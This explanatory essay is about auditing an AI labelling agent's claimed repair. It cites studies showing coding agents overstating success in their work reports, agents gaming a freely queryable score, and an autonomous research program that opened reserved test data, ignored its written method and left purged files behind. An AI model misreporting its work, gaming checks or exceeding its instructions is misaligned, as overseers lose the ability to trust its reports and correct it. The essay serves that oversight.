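After any change to the labeller, a program should therefore compare the old frozen file with the new one and list every record whose label differs. The auditor then samples the dropped flags and any newly added ones separately. In the example, the agent added no flags, so the 48,000 records it never flagged have the same labels as before, and the first audit's estimate that 1% of them are missed tampering still holds. The reader should receive the 50 records whose flags were dropped mixed with the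 100 that are still flagged, without knowing which are which.

The company can restore the 700 old labels from the frozen copy and ask for a narrower fix, such as putting the deleted tests back and running the code against them. The narrower fix will change a different set of labels, which will need its own sample.

### Why the first sample cannot test the repair

Rescoring the original 100 flagged records would take no further reading, since the reader has already judged them. But if the reviewer gave the agent the 18 misjudged records as examples, the agent could clear those 18 flags and change nothing else. The old sample would then have 82 flags and no errors, which would seem to put the error rate below 4%. The audit's estimate was 360 wrong flags in the whole file, so about 342 of the remaining 1,982, or 17%, would still be wrong.

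An agent that repairs the labels in good faith produces a milder form of the same bias. Suppose the wrong flags had ten unrelated causes, each affecting 1.5% of the flags. A random sample of 100 would miss any given cause 22% of the time. If the agent fully fixed every cause that appeared in the sample, the old sample would contain no errors, but on average 3.3% of the original flags would still be wrong. The same bias arises if the agent is given a description of the errors in words but not shown the records.

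The bias grows if the agent can check its score after every attempt. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues let research agents query a score as often as they liked, and the agents found unintended ways to raise it. The researchers advise testing such agents' ideas on entirely held-out datasets. For the company, this means withholding the reader's verdicts from the agent until the audit is over, and then drawing new records for the next audit.

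### How often agents' reports match their work

Coding agents often make claims about their work that the record of their actions doesn't support, which makes their reports less useful as evidence. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 work reports with the commands and results that preceded them. The reports came from a random sample of sessions in SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. In 162 reports (37%), at least one claim contradicted the record or went beyond what the record supported. One researcher made these judgements and another verified them, so they were not independent.

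Some of the false claims were minor. In a case from another part of the study, an agent had added four to-do files to an existing six and reported a total of 14. But most of the false claims that the researchers classified concerned success. They sorted 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported, and 69% of these overstated what the work had achieved. (Claims that users fail to notice might divide up differently.)

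The agents that made overstated claims had often done real work. One agent raised the default limit on a search from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see everything. The page still requested 100 results, so the new default never applied. The labelling agent could make the same mistake if it rewrote its instructions but the relabelling program kept loading the old ones. In another case, an agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy", but the healthy result came from an earlier version of the software.

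Counting complaints would understate the problem, because a wrong label rarely produces an error message and nobody may ever object to it. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analysed 20,574 sessions but could include only problems that developers visibly corrected. The 37% figure avoids this limitation because the researchers checked every report in the sample, whether or not a user had complained.

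Claims of failure seem to be more reliable than claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026) had agents build or improve other agents, then compared their final reports with the record of their work. The record contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed that the work was finished. It contradicted none of the 21 reports in which the agent admitted partial completion or failure. The 95% upper bound on the contradiction rate for those reports is still 13%, but the difference makes sense if agents tend to err towards optimism. The company should therefore act at once if the agent says that a fix failed, and ask for evidence if it says that the fix worked.

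Agents can also fail to follow instructions they have received. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to have language models carry out and write up machine-learning research. Three failed, and the fourth led to a paper at an experimental conference for AI-written work. The coding agent was told to search for the latest version of a software library, but it skipped the search and installed an old version. In one project, it kept returning to an abandoned library despite repeated instructions to use an alternative, because it attributed unrelated errors to the alternative.

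The agents that evaluated these experiments often declared success despite clear failures. Trehan and Chopra traced this to the evaluators reading the coding agent's report files instead of the raw logs, which meant they took its optimistic summaries as evidence. The evaluators sometimes caught problems, such as the coding agent replacing the proposed method with a simpler one. The study covered only four projects and used models from 2025, so it doesn't show how common any of this is today.

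### What logs and code add

If summaries mislead, one remedy is to keep the full record. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) measured how much this helps in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*. They gave two automated research systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, the artificial task of classifying sequences of coloured shapes by a hidden rule. In one experiment they secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so a sound method should have scored no more than about 80% or 70%, respectively.

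In four of its 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported scores between 97% and 100%. Neither system had looked at the test answers. In some runs they had used only part of the data or made up their own, and their papers sometimes didn't mention this. A reader would assume that the score came from the data the researchers had supplied.

Luo and colleagues then tested whether the model Gemini 2.5 Flash could find four kinds of fault. For each kind, it judged 200 projects, half of which had the fault. The researchers had inserted some of the faults by hand. When the model saw only the finished paper, it was right 51% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. When it also had the logs and code, it was right 74% of the time. It flagged 78% of the faulty projects, but also 30% of the sound ones. If only one project in ten were faulty, fewer than a quarter of the projects it flagged would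 have the fault.

Newer models do better. Yang and colleagues built a detector from GPT-6 Astra and a list of the kinds of false claim they had found. It caught 87% of the false or unsupported claims in the sampled reports, and 91% of its alarms were right. When they simply asked the same model whether it could find any unfaithful claims, the figures were 60% and 79%. The team that designed the detector also supplied the reference judgements, so an outside test might be less favourable.

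Even a perfect detector of this kind would establish only that the agent did what it said. If the labelling agent reported that it had stopped flagging records with deleted tests, the logs would confirm that change but not that 392 of the dropped records contained real tampering. A person or a model would have to judge the records to discover that.

### Two abandoned notebooks

A written rule can fail even when the person who wrote it understands the problem well. Christopher Meiklejohn, a software researcher with a PhD, wanted to build SetScope, a tool that names the song the band Goose is playing during a concert. As Meiklejohn (2026) explains in *Science at LLM Speed*, he left the research to a program built from language models. It proposed experiments, wrote and ran the code, interpreted the results and chose what to do next without his approval at each step. He called each long run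 a notebook.

In *The Safeguards Have to Run* (2026), Meiklejohn describes how the first notebook failed to keep training and test data separate. The program was learning to tell whether two recordings were performances of the same song. Meiklejohn had told the agent to keep the two sets apart, and its report showed a clean split. But the agent had divided pairs of recordings rather than individual recordings, so the same performance could appear in one pair during training and in another during the test. Correcting this lowered the score, although some useful signal remained.

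The program then built a detector for improvisation, the parts of a performance in which the band leaves the written song. Where it did not know the musical boundaries, it labelled the first and last ninety seconds as composed and everything in between as improvised.

Meiklejohn asked for a test on 44 performances that the program had not used to set the detector's cut-offs. Six were too short to analyse. On the other 38, the detector repeatedly mistook changes within composed passages for improvisation, because much of the composed music came after the first ninety seconds. He stopped the notebook, but by then he had described the detector on a public web page and shown it to two friends.

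The second notebook began on April 30 with a written method meant to prevent a repetition. The method replaced the ninety-second rule with boundaries based on the music of each song, but the first version of the code still used ninety seconds, and later analyses reused measurements cut at those points. The method also reserved five songs, with 25 recordings, for a single final test, but the program opened 22 of those recordings while it was still choosing its approach. A note in a data file marked them as reserved, but nothing prevented the program from opening them.

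Meiklejohn stopped this notebook on May 6, after it had produced two draft articles and some listening exercises that he had sent to friends. On May 4 he had told the program to delete every file from the first notebook, and it had cleared them from the main project folder. On May 17, after he had removed both notebooks, an inventory showed 1,120 generated files from the abandoned work in storage outside that folder. A later notebook had loaded 131 of them while calculating a cut-off. Removing them changed the result only slightly.

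Some of the project's integrity checks had passed in the meantime. *The Holdout Is a One-Way Door* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes one that compared a stored value with a recalculated one. The two matched, but only because both came from the same contaminated computation. The company would be falsely reassured in the same way if its agent verified the fix by rerunning the same labeller on the 1,300 flags.

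This is one person's account of his own project, and he had reason to write about the failures that taught him most, so it is not evidence of how often autonomous research goes wrong in these ways. He does not conclude that autonomous research is useless. When he returned to the original goal, SetScope proposed the right song at least once for 10 of the 12 performances at a concert in August.

### Which faults an executable check can catch

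Meiklejohn concludes that safeguards have to run inside the process. A written instruction describing a safeguard cannot enforce it, and if a person has to reconstruct every data split, file and constant afterwards, the system has mostly created work for an auditor. Checks would have stopped most of the failures he reports, and the same checks apply to the company's pipeline.

| Failure in SetScope | Check that would stop it | Equivalent for the company |
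|---|---|---|
| Training and test pairs shared a performance | Reject any split that puts a performance on both sides | Reject any split that puts one coding session on both sides |
| The program opened reserved recordings | Block access until someone records a release | Store the reader's verdicts where the agent cannot open them |
| Old files survived the purge | Record the source of every generated file and search for leftovers | Refuse to train on labels that do not come from the audited file |
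| The code used the banned ninety-second rule | Stop if the code contradicts the written method | Stop if the relabelling program loads the old instructions |

The check in the last row is the hardest to build. A program can search the code for the number 90, but that search would pass a rule of 85 seconds. Deciding in general whether code follows written instructions requires a person or a model to interpret them, and either can misread them. The company's equivalent is easier only because comparing two versions of a file requires no interpretation.

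None of these checks tests whether a label means the right thing. Meiklejohn acknowledges that the ninety-second rule could have run on a perfectly isolated test set and still classified minutes of composed music as improvisation. The labelling agent's fix could also pass every check. The right instructions would load, the hashes would match, and the reader's verdicts would stay sealed, but 392 cases of tampering would be missing from the positive examples.

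A program can catch some errors of meaning if people have decided the correct answers beforehand. Suppose the company keeps 30 records in which an agent deleted a test to hide faulty code and 30 in which the deletion was only tidying. The pipeline runs every new version of the labeller on these 60 records and halts if the labeller gets more than two wrong. The fix that cleared every deletion would have failed this check with 30 errors.

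Like planted errors, the 60 records cover only a confusion that people already knew about. They also can't give an error rate, because the agent may adjust its labelling until all 60 come out right. Meiklejohn argues that data which has influenced a system is still useful for debugging it and for unrelated questions, as long as nobody presents it as independent confirmation of that system. The 60 records and the company's first audit sample can both be used this way.

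His objection to human checking is also limited to retracing everything the program did. Reading 150 random records takes seven and a half hours and requires no knowledge of the agent's code. A test of this kind ended his own first notebook, using 38 performances that had not been used to set the detector's cut-offs. Executable checks should enforce the rules about data and files, where they are more reliable than a person, and people should judge whether a sample of the labels fits the definition.

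He suggests asking three questions before calling any check independent: what information it adds, what unfavourable result it could produce, and which claim that result would refute. The fresh sample adds a person's judgement of records the agent did not know would be read. It could have shown 18% errors again, which would have refuted the claim that the flags had improved. The agent's assurance that it has fixed the problem adds only the agent's view of its work.

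### When the agent's report is enough

Requiring a new sample after every change would slow the pipeline without improving the labels much. Many fixes take little work, are easy to undo and can be verified by a program. Suppose the agent reports that it has deleted exact duplicates from the unflagged records. A program can confirm in seconds that every deleted record has an identical copy with the same label in the remaining file, so having a person read 50 of the deleted records would waste time. If something is wrong, someone can restore the frozen copy.

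Whether to read the records also depends on how much a false report would cost. Reading 50 records costs about 250 dollars at the rates assumed earlier. Even if one report in three were wrong and reading the records always exposed the error, accepting the report without reading them would be cheaper whenever a false report cost less than about 750 dollars to discover and undo. Skipping the reading is therefore reasonable for a small trial run that the company will discard anyway. The published figures also support some trust, since nearly two-thirds of the reports that Yang and colleagues sampled contained no claim they judged unfaithful.

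Repairing the tidying error meets only some of these conditions. The repair takes little work and is easy to reverse until training starts. But no program can confirm it without deciding which records are tampering, which is the question the labeller got wrong. Restoring the tests and running the code would settle many cases, if the original environments still exist. Once the company has trained a detector and customers have begun to use it, undoing the repair also means retraining and replacing the detector, so the case for relying on the report becomes much weaker.

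In the duplicates example, the company is trusting the program that compares the files and the backup that makes a mistake harmless, rather than the agent's report. The report is still useful because the company can use it to see what changed and therefore which check to run.

### What the audit record contains

An audit result is useful later only if someone else can find out which labels it describes and how the auditor reached it. The record for the company's two audits could look like this.

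| Entry | First audit | Audit of the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen labels | First label file and its hash | Second label file, its hash, and a list of the 700 changed labels |
| Version of the labeller | Model, settings, definition and first prompt | Same model, settings and definition, second prompt |
| Seed | Rolled with dice after freezing the file | A new seed, rolled after freezing the second file |
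| Items read | 100 flagged and 300 unflagged | 100 still flagged and 50 dropped |
| Reader's judgements | 18 wrong flags, 3 missed cases | 4 wrong flags, 28 dropped cases of tampering |
| Decision | Stop and repair | Restore the 700 old labels and try a narrower fix |

The audit file should include the reader's judgement on each record, not just the totals, along with the unclear cases and any verdict that the reader later revised. It should record the decision with a name, a date and the stopping rule that applied at the time. It should also list who has seen each sample, because a sample that has influenced the labeller cannot be used to test it again. Meiklejohn's rebuilt system keeps a permanent note of this kind whenever someone opens an evaluation.

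The record should also include the agent's description of its fix, marked as a claim and stored next to the raw logs. The company should keep the whole record where the agent cannot edit it. Another person can then use the seed and the frozen file to draw the same 150 records, check them against the same definition, and recount the errors.
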